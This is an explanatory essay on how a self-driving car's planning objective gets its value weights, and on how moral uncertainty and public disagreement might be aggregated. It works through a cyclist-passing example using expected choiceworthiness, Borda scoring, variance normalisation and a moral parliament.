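# Moral Uncertainty and Public Input in Setting the Objective of an Automated Vehicle

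## How a driving system gets its objective, and why the right one is disputed

An automated vehicle is driven entirely by software, at least under stated conditions, such as within a mapped city. The software's objective is whatever its engineers built or trained it to achieve, including how it trades one aim against another. Its aims include getting the passenger across town quickly, protecting the passenger, protecting everyone else, obeying traffic law and braking gently. These aims conflict many times in an ordinary trip, and some of the conflicts set one person's risk against another's. Philosophers have no generally accepted theory for settling such trade-offs, so somebody has to decide them another way. The proposals include weighing moral theories by how much confidence each deserves, surveying the public, letting owners choose, and giving the decision to expert bodies, citizens'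 panels or legislatures.

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), published in Fortune magazine, reports that the robotaxi company Waymo gives more than half a million driverless rides a week on city streets. Waymo says that over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, and 93% fewer involving pedestrians. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), an independent study of roughly 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's robotaxis, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

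Even so, on November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three of them had entered an active construction closure, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Sataua reports that nobody was hurt, but Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides in every market. The company cited injuries per mile, while the regulator cited particular things the cars had done. Both are reasonable ways to judge a driver. A low injury rate does not settle who bears the remaining risk or which rules a car may bend.

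### How the software picks a path

Driving software runs a loop, typically several times a second, because the scene keeps changing. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) supply data about the scene. The software predicts where other road users may go over the next few seconds and generates possible paths for the car. A component called the trajectory planner then scores the paths and picks the best one.

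Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a current system in which one component combines sensor readings for fast reactions. A slower component interprets camera images of unusual situations, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is technically clear. A third uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate paths for the car. A separate layer then checks those paths. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this check as a test against physical limits and traffic law, with a hard stop for any path that fails.

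Some companies build their cars differently. In an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said competitors increasingly rely on "end-to-end" systems, in which a single model turns sensor data directly into driving commands. Engineers still give such a model an objective, but they do it through training and cannot read the objective off the finished model as a list of priorities.

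In *The folly of trolleys*, Roff (2018) describes automated driving as a partially observed Markov decision process, the mathematical model she thinks best fits the task. In this model of repeated choice, the decision-maker sees only part of its surroundings, assigns probabilities to the rest, and picks the action with the highest expected reward, giving less weight to later rewards. The car makes a long series of small decisions, each of which changes the odds for the next, rather than a single decision with known results. The method can be used to find a good action only after someone has defined the reward. Roff gives that job to the engineers, who have to specify the task and decide which aim gives way when two conflict, such as saving energy and keeping riders comfortable.

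### Where the value judgements enter

The planner's scoring formula gives each aim a weight. A chapter in *Autonomes Fahren*, a volume on the technical, legal and social sides of automated driving, gives a harmless example with two weights, one penalising departures from the intended line and the other penalising sudden changes of steering angle. With a higher steering weight, the car drifts a little off line to keep the wheel steady, while a lower one makes it follow the line more closely with sharper corrections. Choosing between these doesn't require a moral theory, but the same kind of weight also determines how much the car may increase the danger to a cyclist to save its passenger a minute.

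Someone must also decide whose risk the objective counts. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) simulated 683 traffic scenarios with three versions of a planner. The first counted risk only from the automated vehicle's perspective, the second counted it only from the perspective of other road users, and the third averaged the two. In one left turn at a T-junction, the first version went ahead, while the other two stopped to let a car pass. Across the simulations, the averaging version put 7.5% to 8.7% more risk on the automated vehicle than the first version did, and cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. These percentages are rough, because the simulated traffic did not react to the car and the researchers assigned by hand how well other road users could anticipate it. The direction is plausible and the trade-off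 seems good, but the passenger carries the extra risk and might want a say in the choice.

Safety margins, unlike weights, can't be traded off against other goals. An engineer who sets a minimum gap to a bicycle, or a top speed past a pedestrian crossing, rules out some paths however much time they would save. A car that crawled past every crossing would hardly ever hurt anyone, but it would be poor transport. Any speed limit in the code is therefore an answer to a question raised in an essay published by the World Economic Forum (2018), which is what speed is safe enough. According to the same essay, small changes in how computer-driven cars accelerate, corner and brake would also have huge effects on energy use and emissions if every car in a country made them.

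Training data also carry values, but less visibly. *Automatic Tuning of Autonomous Vehicle Cost Functions Based on Human Driving Data* (Kazemi, Bradley and colleagues, 2018), a patent application for Uber, describes a system that adjusts the planner's weights automatically until its plans resemble human driving. Engineers then don't have to choose each weight, but the system adopts whatever balance the recorded drivers struck. If those drivers squeezed past cyclists, the software will learn to do the same. Rewards raise the same issue. Waymo says it trains its driving model partly in simulation, with rewards or penalties for the model's actions. A second model, the Critic, flags poor driving, and Waymo's engineers have tuned it to catch faults ranging from danger and law-breaking to uncomfortable braking. The training has to reflect some judgment of how bad a harsh stop is compared with a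 minor breach of a traffic rule, even if nobody wrote that judgment down.

A company must then decide when the software is good enough to release. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) sets out the twelve criteria that Waymo uses. The company compares predicted collision rates, sorted by severity, with a human benchmark. It checks improper stops and slowdowns, including the delay they cause other vehicles, against target rates. It also reviews how well the software follows road rules and how it behaves near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The paper omits the numerical targets on the grounds that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry still has no consensus on how a company should show that its cars are ready.

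Regulation narrows the choice of objective but does not settle it. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) examines United Nations Regulation 157 and the European Union's Regulation 2022/1426. Both treat safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and take human driving as the baseline, but track tests cannot determine how much risk is unreasonable, or for whom. The review also finds it unclear how either regulation could handle concerns that net accident statistics miss.

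Most of these judgements concern uneventful driving, but public debate has focused on unavoidable crashes. It usually relies on trolley problems, which are stylised choices about whom to kill, and philosophers dispute their relevance. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, calls the question of which values a car's decision-making should reflect the "moral design problem", and observes that it arises with or without a crash. For example, a car nearing a crossing needs some rule for how hard to brake when a pedestrian at the kerb might step out. Tolksdorf and colleagues describe an even milder case, in which an automated vehicle overtakes through a slower car's blind spot and cuts in ahead of it. The manoeuvre may be objectively safe and still frighten the people in the slower car, and a planner that counts only its own risk will not take their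 fear into account.

### Facts, moral uncertainty and moral disagreement

People can be at a loss about what a car should do for quite different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

Nobody knows whether the pedestrian at the kerb will step into the road. This is uncertainty about facts, and Keeling models it with two possible worlds, one for each outcome. The car assigns a probability to each. Better sensors and more driving data improve the estimate, and engineers are good at this sort of problem.

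Suppose an engineer has all the relevant facts. She knows how many passengers and pedestrians each braking policy will injure, and that gentler braking shifts some risk from passengers to pedestrians. She may still not know whether a carmaker owes its own passengers special protection or must give everyone's safety equal weight. This is moral uncertainty, which means not knowing which moral view is correct even when the facts are known, so more driving data will not resolve it.

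Moral disagreement means that people hold different moral views, however sure each of them is. Suppose an automated car is stuck behind a slow cyclist on a road with a solid centre line. A traffic officer is certain that the car must not cross the line, while a commuter two cars back is just as certain that it should, since the road ahead is empty. Neither of them is in doubt, but the car's software still has to either cross the line or stay behind the cyclist.

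Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, distinguish lacking information from not knowing what one ought to do. They add that most writing on the second problem considers a single person examining her own beliefs, whereas an AI system has to serve a society with many sets of values. Even if an engineer found the correct moral theory, the public might reject it. Keeling accepts that a solution needs broad acceptance in society but argues that this is not enough, because the public could be wrong, and there would be reason to reject immoral principles even if society collectively favoured them. Skill with probabilities neither identifies the right moral theory nor wins public acceptance for it, because a car can maximise expected value only after somebody has said what has value.

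### The cyclist example

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, start from a case in which a Tesla running the company's driver-assistance software stayed behind a cyclist on a no-passing road while a human driver overtook illegally. They simulated a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a two-lane road with no oncoming traffic. The car could follow the cyclist or overtake with a small, medium or large gap. They scored each option from the standpoints of a policymaker, a driver and a cyclist. The policymaker's score fell as the car strayed over the centre line, the driver's fell with time spent following, and the cyclist's fell when the car came close or followed for a long time.

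When the three standpoints were weighted equally, the small-gap overtake ranked first and following ranked last. Following ranked first when the policymaker's standpoint got more weight, and the large-gap overtake ranked first when the cyclist's did. The researchers chose the scoring curves themselves, so the equal-weight result is weak evidence about what any real cyclist would prefer. The more telling result is that small shifts in the weights changed which path ranked first. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not determine which weights are ethically right.

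A simpler case with invented numbers, the cyclist example, shows the conflict precisely. An automated vehicle comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road with a solid centre line. It can Wait behind the cyclist, make a Close pass within its own lane, or make a Wide pass that uses part of the oncoming lane. Waiting risks a rear-end collision with an impatient driver behind. The Close pass puts all the danger on the cyclist. The Wide pass gives the cyclist room but exposes the people in the vehicle and in any oncoming car to a head-on crash. The figures are serious injuries per ten million manoeuvres and exclude delay to keep the arithmetic short.

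| Option | Cyclist | Car occupant | Oncoming driver | Total | Highest for any one person | Traffic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 | Keeps both |
| Close pass | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | Breaks the minimum-gap rule |
| Wide pass | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 | Crosses a solid line |

The rates are tiny. Five injuries in ten million passes is one in two million. But a fleet that gave half a million rides a week, and passed one such cyclist per ride, would make ten million passes in twenty weeks.

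Three hypothetical people accept every number in the table. The first thinks the car should cause the *least total harm*, because an injury is equally bad whoever suffers it. She ranks Close pass first, with a total harm of 5, then Wait with 6 and Wide pass with 7. Her critics will point out that the cyclist bears all the risk of a close pass, while only the people in the car benefit.

The second would *protect the person most at risk*. He ranks the options by the highest individual figure in each row, preferring the lowest, which puts Wide pass first with 3, Wait second with 4 and Close pass last with 5. Under his ranking, nobody has to bear a very large share of the risk for the convenience of others. However, the Wide pass would cause two more injuries in every ten million manoeuvres than the Close pass, and it puts at risk an oncoming driver who had no part in the situation.

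The third thinks the car should *keep the rules*, because traffic law lets strangers predict one another and a company should not decide which parts of it to follow. She puts Wait first and ranks the two passes equally, since each breaks one rule. By choosing Wait, she accepts one more injury than with the Close pass. Her ranking also gives the software no way to choose between the passes if it cannot wait.

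So each view ranks a different option first. Only the rule-keeper ranks Wait first, but Wait is the only option that none of the three ranks last or tied for last.

The disagreement depends on the facts. If better protection against rear-end collisions cut the car occupant's figure under Wait from 4 to 2, Wait would have a total of 4 and a highest individual figure of 2. All three people would then choose it, each for a different reason. Safety engineering will end some moral disputes on the road in this way, but these three people still disagree when the occupant's figure is 4.

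## Weighing moral theories by how much confidence each deserves

The three people in the cyclist example are each sure of one view. Suppose instead that a single engineer has to decide what the car will do. She accepts every figure in the table and sees something right in all three views. Her credence, or degree of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.45 that the car should cause the least total harm, 0.35 that it should protect the person most at risk, and 0.20 that it should keep the rules. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) ask what someone in her position should do. They found only one modern book and fewer than twenty articles that dealt with the problem at length, although Catholic theologians argued over similar questions from the sixteenth century.

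Most of the proposed answers need a score for how good each option is if a given theory is correct, which philosophers call its choiceworthiness. Under the first theory, an option loses one point per injury in its total, and under the second, one point per injury in its highest individual figure. Under the third, Wait scores zero and each pass loses k points for breaking a rule. We leave k unspecified because traffic law doesn't set how many injuries crossing a solid line should count as.

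| Option | Least total harm (credence 0.45) | Person most at risk (0.35) | Keep the rules (0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | −6 | −4 | 0 |
| Close pass | −5 | −5 | −k |
| Wide pass | −7 | −3 | −k |

### Following the favourite theory

The simplest rule is to act on whichever theory has the highest credence. For the engineer, that theory is least total harm, so the car makes the Close pass. She doesn't have to compare scores between theories, and she can ignore k.

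Her answer depends on how she counts theories, though. Suppose she notices that "least total harm" covers two slightly different views, one that counts only serious injuries and one that also gives minor injuries a little weight. Both put Close pass first, and she splits her 0.45 evenly between them. Each now has 0.225, so protecting the person most at risk becomes her favourite theory, at 0.35. The car now makes the Wide pass, even though nothing about the road or her reasons has changed.

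Gustafsson and Torpman, whom MacAskill and colleagues discuss, defend the rule of following one's favourite theory. They reply that two theories count as one if the decision-maker is certain never to face a case where they conflict. By that test, almost every variation on a view is a separate theory. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Tracy, who has 2% credence in utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total wellbeing. She has 1% credence in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. In the choice she faces, the act that utilitarianism requires is wrong according to all 98 versions. The rule still requires her to follow utilitarianism because it is her favourite theory, so she must do what she is 98% sure is wrong.

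She could instead choose the option most likely to be right, whichever theories support it. Splitting a theory in two then makes no difference. The engineer would again choose Close pass, which has a 0.45 probability of being right, against 0.35 for Wide pass and 0.20 for Wait. But this rule ignores how wrong an option might be. In another of the book's cases, Susan is evenly split on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters morally. One of her options is fine if it doesn't and extremely wrong if it does, a second is the reverse, and a third is slightly wrong either way. She would not choose the third option under either rule, because no theory ranks it first. Yet most careful people would choose it, because it is the only option that avoids an even chance of doing something extremely wrong.

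### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill and colleagues' default rule takes account of both confidence and stakes. An option's expected choiceworthiness is its choiceworthiness averaged over the theories, with each theory weighted by its credence:

EC(a) = C(T₁) × CW₁(a) + C(T₂) × CW₂(a) + … + C(Tₙ) × CWₙ(a)

Here a is an option, C(T₁) is the credence in the first theory, and CW₁(a) is the option's score on that theory. The engineer should choose the option with the highest result. Her sums are:

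- Wait: 0.45 × (−6) + 0.35 × (−4) + 0.20 × 0 = −4.1
- Close pass: 0.45 × (−5) + 0.35 × (−5) + 0.20 × (−k) = −4.0 − 0.2k
- Wide pass: 0.45 × (−7) + 0.35 × (−3) + 0.20 × (−k) = −4.2 − 0.2k

Wide pass always comes out 0.2 behind Close pass. Wait beats Close pass only if k is greater than 0.5. This is a low threshold because a point is one serious injury per ten million manoeuvres, so the engineer would only have to think twenty million illegal passes worse than one serious injury. More generally, Wait beats Close pass when the credence in rule-keeping, multiplied by k, exceeds the gap between the other two credences, which is 0.10 here. If she were equally confident in the two injury-based views, any k above zero would be enough.

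The main argument for the rule is that people already handle uncertainty about facts this way. MacAskill and colleagues consider a bet that pays $1 if the thousandth digit of π is a 7. The answer is fixed and necessary, just as moral truths would be, but someone who hasn't worked it out should value the bet at about 10 cents. They also describe Sophie, who is unsure whether chickens count as persons and doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what makes something a person. If moral doubt called for a different method, she might have to find out which kind of doubt she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which would be odd.

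The rule also suits driving software, since a trajectory planner already computes weighted sums. Suryana and colleagues left open where the weights for their three standpoints should come from, and credences are one possible source.

### Comparing stakes across theories

The engineer still needs a value for k, but it is doubtful that one exists, because some theories only rank options. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that Kant's ethics ranks murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need, but gives no way to tell which gap is larger. A strict rule-keeper might likewise say that Wait is right and both passes are wrong, but decline to put numbers on those judgments.

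Other theories do give meaningful sizes to the gaps between options, but they share no common unit. On a theory of rights, it is wrong to kill one person to save fifty, while a utilitarian thinks it wrong not to, and nobody can say on which theory more is at stake. Setting two theories' scales equal in a case where they agree can fail too. MacAskill and colleagues try this with utilitarianism and a version of prioritarianism that values a life at the square root of its length. In their example, a drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years each. Both theories make saving two people exactly twice as good as saving one, so it seems natural to match the scales there. But the exchange rate between the theories then depends on whose lives are used to set it. If the women are 16, saving one of them is worth 9 units to the utilitarian and 1 to the prioritarian, since √25 − √16 = 1. If they are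 64, it is worth 9 and about 0.54.

The engineer's first two columns have the same difficulty. A point in one may not equal a point in the other, even though both are in injuries. Someone who cares about protecting the person most at risk might think that concentrating an extra injury on one person is twice as bad as adding one to the total. Doubling the second column, with k at zero, gives Close pass −5.75, Wait −5.5 and Wide pass −5.25. The car would now make the Wide pass, even though nobody's credences or rankings have changed.

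A theory held with little confidence can also decide the outcome if the stakes it assigns are high enough, a problem known as fanaticism. Suppose the engineer's credence in rule-keeping falls to 0.01, with 0.56 in least total harm and 0.43 in protecting the person most at risk. Wait then wins if 0.01k is greater than 0.13, so k must be above 13. If each breach counted as very serious under rule-keeping, with k at 1,000, a credence of only 0.0002 would be enough for Wait to win. If breaking the rule were absolutely forbidden, k would be infinite and any credence above zero would be enough.

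Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a human. Because cars kill many insects, an engineer who gave that theory a one-in-a-million chance of being true might have to conclude that the car should not be driven. Some people would accept that the stakes justify this, as they would for a small risk of a real catastrophe. But the conclusion depends on the size of the stakes, which the theory's supporters can set as high as they like, and a carmaker could hardly defend an objective determined by one very unlikely theory.

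### Borda scoring

One response is to use only the rankings. For theories that rank options with no measure of how much better one is than another, MacAskill and colleagues borrow Borda scoring from elections. An option earns one point for each option it beats on a given theory and half a point for each tie. They then weight each theory's points by the credence assigned to it.

Under least total harm, Close pass earns 2 points, Wait 1 and Wide pass 0. Under protecting the person most at risk, Wide pass earns 2, Wait 1 and Close pass 0. Under rule-keeping, Wait earns 2, and Close pass and Wide pass tie at 0.5 each. Weighted by confidence in each theory, Wait's total is 0.45 × 1 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 = 1.2, compared with 1.0 for Close pass and 0.8 for Wide pass. The car therefore waits, and no one has to choose a value for k.

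A rival method compares options in pairs and chooses any option that beats every other one. Here it also selects Wait, by 0.55 to 0.45 against Close pass and by 0.65 to 0.35 against Wide pass. MacAskill and colleagues reject such methods because, unlike Borda scoring, they can produce a worse result by a theory's own standard when confidence in that theory rises. In their example, a military commander called Jane has four ways of getting aid through enemy territory. One pairwise method first selects option D. When Jane raises her credence in one theory from 1/16 to 5/20, the method switches to B, which that theory ranks below D.

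Borda scoring also has a serious weakness. Suppose the software considers another option, Very close pass, which causes 5.5 injuries, all to the cyclist, and breaks the minimum-gap rule. It is worse than Close pass on least total harm and on protecting the person most at risk, and tied with it on rule-keeping, so there is no reason to choose it. But Close pass gains a point on each of the first two views for beating it, which changes the totals to 1.90 for Close pass, 1.75 for Wait, 1.25 for Wide pass and 1.10 for Very close pass. Adding a useless option has made the car pass instead of wait. Plain Borda scoring is therefore a poor choice for driving software, because a planner that generates many similar paths would constantly cause this problem.

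### Variance normalisation

Ranking also loses information when a theory does measure the gaps between options. Variance normalisation keeps the relative sizes of those gaps but puts all the theories on the same scale. For each theory, the engineer subtracts the average score from every option's score, then divides by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. She then takes the credence-weighted sum as before.

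The scores for least total harm are −6, −5 and −7, with an average of −6 and a standard deviation of 0.82. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives 0 for Wait, 1.22 for Close pass and −1.22 for Wide pass. For protecting the person most at risk, the results in the same order are 0, −1.22 and 1.22. For rule-keeping, the standard deviation is 0.47k, so k cancels out and leaves 1.41 for Wait and −0.71 for each pass. Wait again has the highest weighted total, at 0.28, compared with −0.02 for Close pass and −0.26 for Wide pass.

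MacAskill and colleagues argue that only this method gives theories "equal say" when their scores have no common unit. They prefer it to an earlier proposal by the philosopher Ted Lockhart, which rescales each theory's scores so that the best and worst options are equally far apart. In the cyclist example, though, each of these methods amounts to choosing a value for k. Borda scoring gives the same choice as expected choiceworthiness with k at 1.5, variance normalisation with k at about 1.73, and Lockhart's method with k at 2.

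| Method | Wait | Close pass | Wide pass | Choice | Value of k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness, breaches cost nothing | −4.1 | −4.0 | −4.2 | Close pass | 0, set by hand |
| Expected choiceworthiness, breaches cost a point | −4.1 | −4.2 | −4.4 | Wait | 1, set by hand |
| Borda scoring | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | Wait | 1.5, implied |
| Variance normalisation | 0.28 | −0.02 | −0.26 | Wait | 1.73, implied |

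The engineer therefore still relies on an exchange rate between rules and injuries, but a formula now sets it. The formula would set the same rate whether a rule-keeper thought crossing this line was trivial or outrageous. This protects her from fanaticism. With only 0.01 credence in rule-keeping, both Borda scoring and variance normalisation select Close pass, however large k is. But it also prevents a theory from counting for more in a case where more is at stake. Normalising over many driving situations at once, instead of one at a time, would partly fix this, because a small breach would then carry less weight than a serious one.

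### The moral parliament

Another approach replaces the formula with negotiation. Bostrom (2009), a philosopher, proposed imagining a parliament to which each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to its credence. He called the model a kind of metaphor and admitted it left a good deal open. Newberry and Ord fill in some of the details. The delegates first bargain, by trading support across questions or agreeing on a compromise. They then vote, believing that a lottery will decide and that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. The belief in a lottery gives even a majority a reason to bargain, since each vote for an option it strongly opposes appears to raise that option's chance of winning.

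The engineer's parliament has 45 delegates for least total harm, 35 for protecting the person most at risk and 20 for keeping the rules. If they all vote for their first choice, Close pass wins with 45 votes. But Wait is exactly halfway between the two passes on both injury-based views, so 35 delegates from each of those camps can switch to Wait together without either camp expecting to lose anything. The switch would cut the chance of a broken rule in the lottery from 80% to 10%, so the rule-keepers have good reason to offer something in another vote in exchange. If they do, Wait wins by 90 votes to 10.

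Newberry and Ord point out that expected choiceworthiness tends to favour extreme options over compromises. If the engineer had no credence in rule-keeping, Wait could at best tie for first under this approach, even though neither injury-based view ranks it last. A parliament, by contrast, can settle on the compromise. It also resists fanaticism, because a theory's number of delegates depends only on the credence it receives, not on the stakes it assigns.

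The parliament can be inconsistent, however. Suppose three theories each have a third of the delegates, and they rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two-thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. Taking such choices one at a time can produce a series of decisions that every theory ranks below some other available series. Negotiating all the choices at once would avoid this, but nobody could work out the result. Newberry and Ord cite a proof by Nick Beckstead that any method must be reckless about tiny chances of enormous stakes, too timid about them, or inconsistent in this way.

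A carmaker is better placed here than an individual because it sets one objective for millions of manoeuvres and can bundle many of the choices in advance. It would still need to know how the delegates bargain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) develop the parliamentary idea using the mathematical theory of bargaining in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Until someone settles on a particular version of the idea, two engineers with identical credences could reach different answers by imagining different negotiations.

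### Trying the methods in machines

In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) list a 2017 chapter by Bhargava and Kim, *Autonomous vehicles and moral uncertainty*, among several attempts to use these ideas to combine the values of different groups in society. The most detailed experiments so far have used settings much simpler than a road.

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained software agents that learn by trial and reward. The agents faced trolley problems on a small grid, where a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent acts. The researchers wrote the scores for two theories by hand. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while a simple form of deontology (ethics based on duties and prohibitions) counts only people the agent itself harms. Because an agent makes a series of decisions, they scored each action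 by the total choiceworthiness the agent could expect from then on. They then normalised those scores by their average variance over the situations the agent met.

They compared variance normalisation with a method that gives each theory a budget of votes, used to get the best outcome by that theory's standards. When the agent faced a single choice, the budget method always followed the theory with the higher credence, whether the trolley was about to hit two people or many. It also rarely compromised. In one version, the agent could push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing. The utilitarian scores were −1, −2 and minus the number of people on the main track, in that order, and the deontological scores were −4, −1 and 0. Diverting the trolley is not the best option under either theory but is tolerable under both. Variance normalisation selected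 it when the credences were close, while the budget method almost never did.

Variance normalisation went wrong when the researchers added a "doomsday" action that neither theory would choose, scored at −300 by the utilitarian theory and −10 by the deontological one. The agent became much more likely to do nothing. Suppose the scores are normalised within a single choice, with five people on the main track. Each theory's preference between diverting the trolley and doing nothing has a strength of 2 before the doomsday option is added. Adding it reduces the strength to 0.03 for the utilitarian theory and 0.22 for the deontological one, because the utilitarian scores are now spread over a far wider range. A car almost always has some catastrophic path open to it, such as swerving into a crowd. Engineers would have to decide which paths to leave out before normalising, and that choice would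 change the weight of each theory. Arrow's theorem, a result about voting, implies that no voting method of this kind can avoid every such flaw.

The credences and scores in these experiments did not come from real people. Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don't Know*, tried to estimate both from people's choices. In their experiment, 99 regular car commuters in the Netherlands each considered 16 proposed transport policies and chose either to support each one or to keep things as they were, giving 1,584 choices. Each policy would raise or lower vehicle tax by €300 a year, commuting time by 20 minutes a day, serious injuries by 100 a year and road deaths by five a year.

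The researchers fitted a latent class model, which assumes that the population contains a few hidden groups with different priorities and estimates each group's size and what its members care about. They settled on three groups. About 14% of people showed a clear preference only for lower tax, about 65% wanted improvements on all four measures, above all fewer injuries, and about 22% cared most about saving time. They then treated each group as a moral theory, with its share of the population as the credence in that theory, and averaged the groups' scores, weighted by these credences.

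The researchers compared this three-group model with one that gave the whole population a single set of priorities. The two models ranked the original 16 policies identically. Of 5,000 randomly generated pairs of policies, they ranked 85 (1.7%) differently. In three of the sharper disagreements, the three-group model ranked the safer policy higher even though it required more tax or time. The researchers take this as evidence that moral uncertainty is worth modelling, but the effect is small. A standard statistical test also supported using at least four groups, but the researchers chose three, partly because more would have been hard to interpret.

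The scores are also hard to compare between groups, because the model assumes the same amount of random error in every group's answers. If one group answers more consistently than another, it will appear to have stronger preferences. The weighted average will then give that group more influence over decisions about road deaths, although consistency in a questionnaire seems a poor reason to do so.

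### Credences that depend on the action

Szabo and Modgil think that credences measured in surveys should change with the circumstances. In their example, a firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save only one of two rooms. One holds scarce insulin that many patients may need, and the other holds an unconscious patient. The country is under military blockade, and the insulin's value depends on how long the blockade lasts, which a small robot with little time may predict badly. For each action, they therefore multiply the credence in each theory by a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how reliable the theory's verdict is in the circumstances, then rescale the results to add up to 1.

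In one case, the robot starts with credence 0.6 in act utilitarianism, which judges each action by its consequences, and 0.4 in a two-level theory, which applies rules where they exist and otherwise calculates consequences. Both theories rate the left room one point higher than the right. The two-level theory's verdict on the right room rests on a rule about saving lives, so it is the only one of the four verdicts that needs no forecast. It keeps a reliability of 1, while the other three get 0.1.

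| Theory | Left room: credence | Left room: score | Right room: credence | Right room: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.60 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level theory | 0.40 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

The robot goes to the right room, although both theories rank it second. This breaks the weak Pareto principle, which says that if every theory ranks one option above another, the combined ranking must too. Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen with a broad class of methods. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within separate groups reverses when the groups are combined, and do not regard it as a fault. In a well-known case at the University of California, Berkeley, women had higher admission rates than men in four of the six largest departments but a lower rate overall, largely because more of them applied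 to departments that were hard to get into.

The reversal depends on where the two-level theory's scale happens to start. MacAskill and colleagues point out that adding the same number to all of a theory's scores leaves its judgements unchanged, since only the gaps between options matter. Subtracting 3 from both of the two-level theory's scores gives the left room 1 and the right room 0, so the theory still ranks the left room one point higher. But the robot's totals are now 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, so it goes left. Szabo and Modgil could avoid this dependence only by giving the theories a shared and meaningful zero, which is harder to find than a shared unit. With the same credences for both actions, the left room wins by exactly one point whatever those credences are.

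The comparison with Berkeley doesn't justify the result either. The arithmetic is the same, with theories in place of departments and rooms in place of men and women. But the number of women who applied to each department and the overall admission rate are facts, whereas credence in act utilitarianism is confidence that the theory is true. That confidence can't sensibly be 0.6 for one room and 0.13 for the other. Besides, anyone asking whether the departments treated women worse should look at each department separately. The equivalent for the robot is to look at each theory separately, and both theories favour the left room.

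Szabo and Modgil are right that a machine with poor forecasts should rely on them less. But poor forecasts reflect uncertainty about facts, which the robot can handle by averaging over the blockade's possible outcomes. Likewise, if fog makes it hard for a car to judge its distance from a cyclist, the engineer should raise the estimated risk of the Close pass, but the fog gives her no reason to be less confident that injuries matter.

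### Whether popularity can stand in for credence

All of these methods need a credence for each theory, which is a judgement about how likely the theory is to be correct. MacAskill and colleagues mostly leave aside what credence each theory deserves. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest using the system designer's own beliefs or a survey of the people affected. Martinho and colleagues, and Szabo and Modgil, use the share of people who hold each view. Shares are easy to measure and, like credences, are numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, but they measure how many people hold a view rather than how likely it is to be correct.

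The share of people who hold a view can differ greatly from the confidence that view deserves. In the Dutch results, about 14% of the commuters seemed to care mainly about paying less vehicle tax. That doesn't mean anyone should be 14% confident that vehicle tax is all that matters morally when deciding how many people may die on the roads. Those commuters may not have been expressing a moral view at all. The sample also contained only car commuters, and a survey of cyclists might have given quite different shares.

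Popularity can be evidence that a view is correct, but the share of people who hold a view usually differs from the confidence it deserves. Suppose 101 people judge a question with two possible answers, each independently has a 55% chance of being right, and 56 of them choose the first answer. Someone who started out undecided should now be about 90% confident in that answer, even though only 55% of the group chose it. If most of the 56 had copied their answer from the same newspaper, she should be much less confident. How strongly a share supports a view depends on how people reached their views, which surveys of preferences seldom record.

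A better defence of using shares is that they are fair. A carmaker might weight views by popularity because everyone who uses the road deserves an equal say, whether or not they are likely to be right. This is a respectable reason, but it addresses moral disagreement rather than moral uncertainty, and it brings in problems that the engineer doesn't have. She knows what each theory implies, but a carmaker that polls the public has to rely on the rankings people report, and they can lie to get a better result.

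In one hypothetical town, everyone shares the engineer's doubts, with credences of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. In another, 45% of people are certain that the car should cause the least total harm, 35% are certain that it should protect the person most at risk, and 20% are certain that it should follow the rules. A carmaker that averaged the views in each town would get the same three numbers and, with k above 0.5, would make its cars wait behind cyclists in both. Everyone in the first town could accept this reasoning as their own, but four in five people in the second would be sure that the car had made the wrong choice.

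## What surveys of driving dilemmas measure

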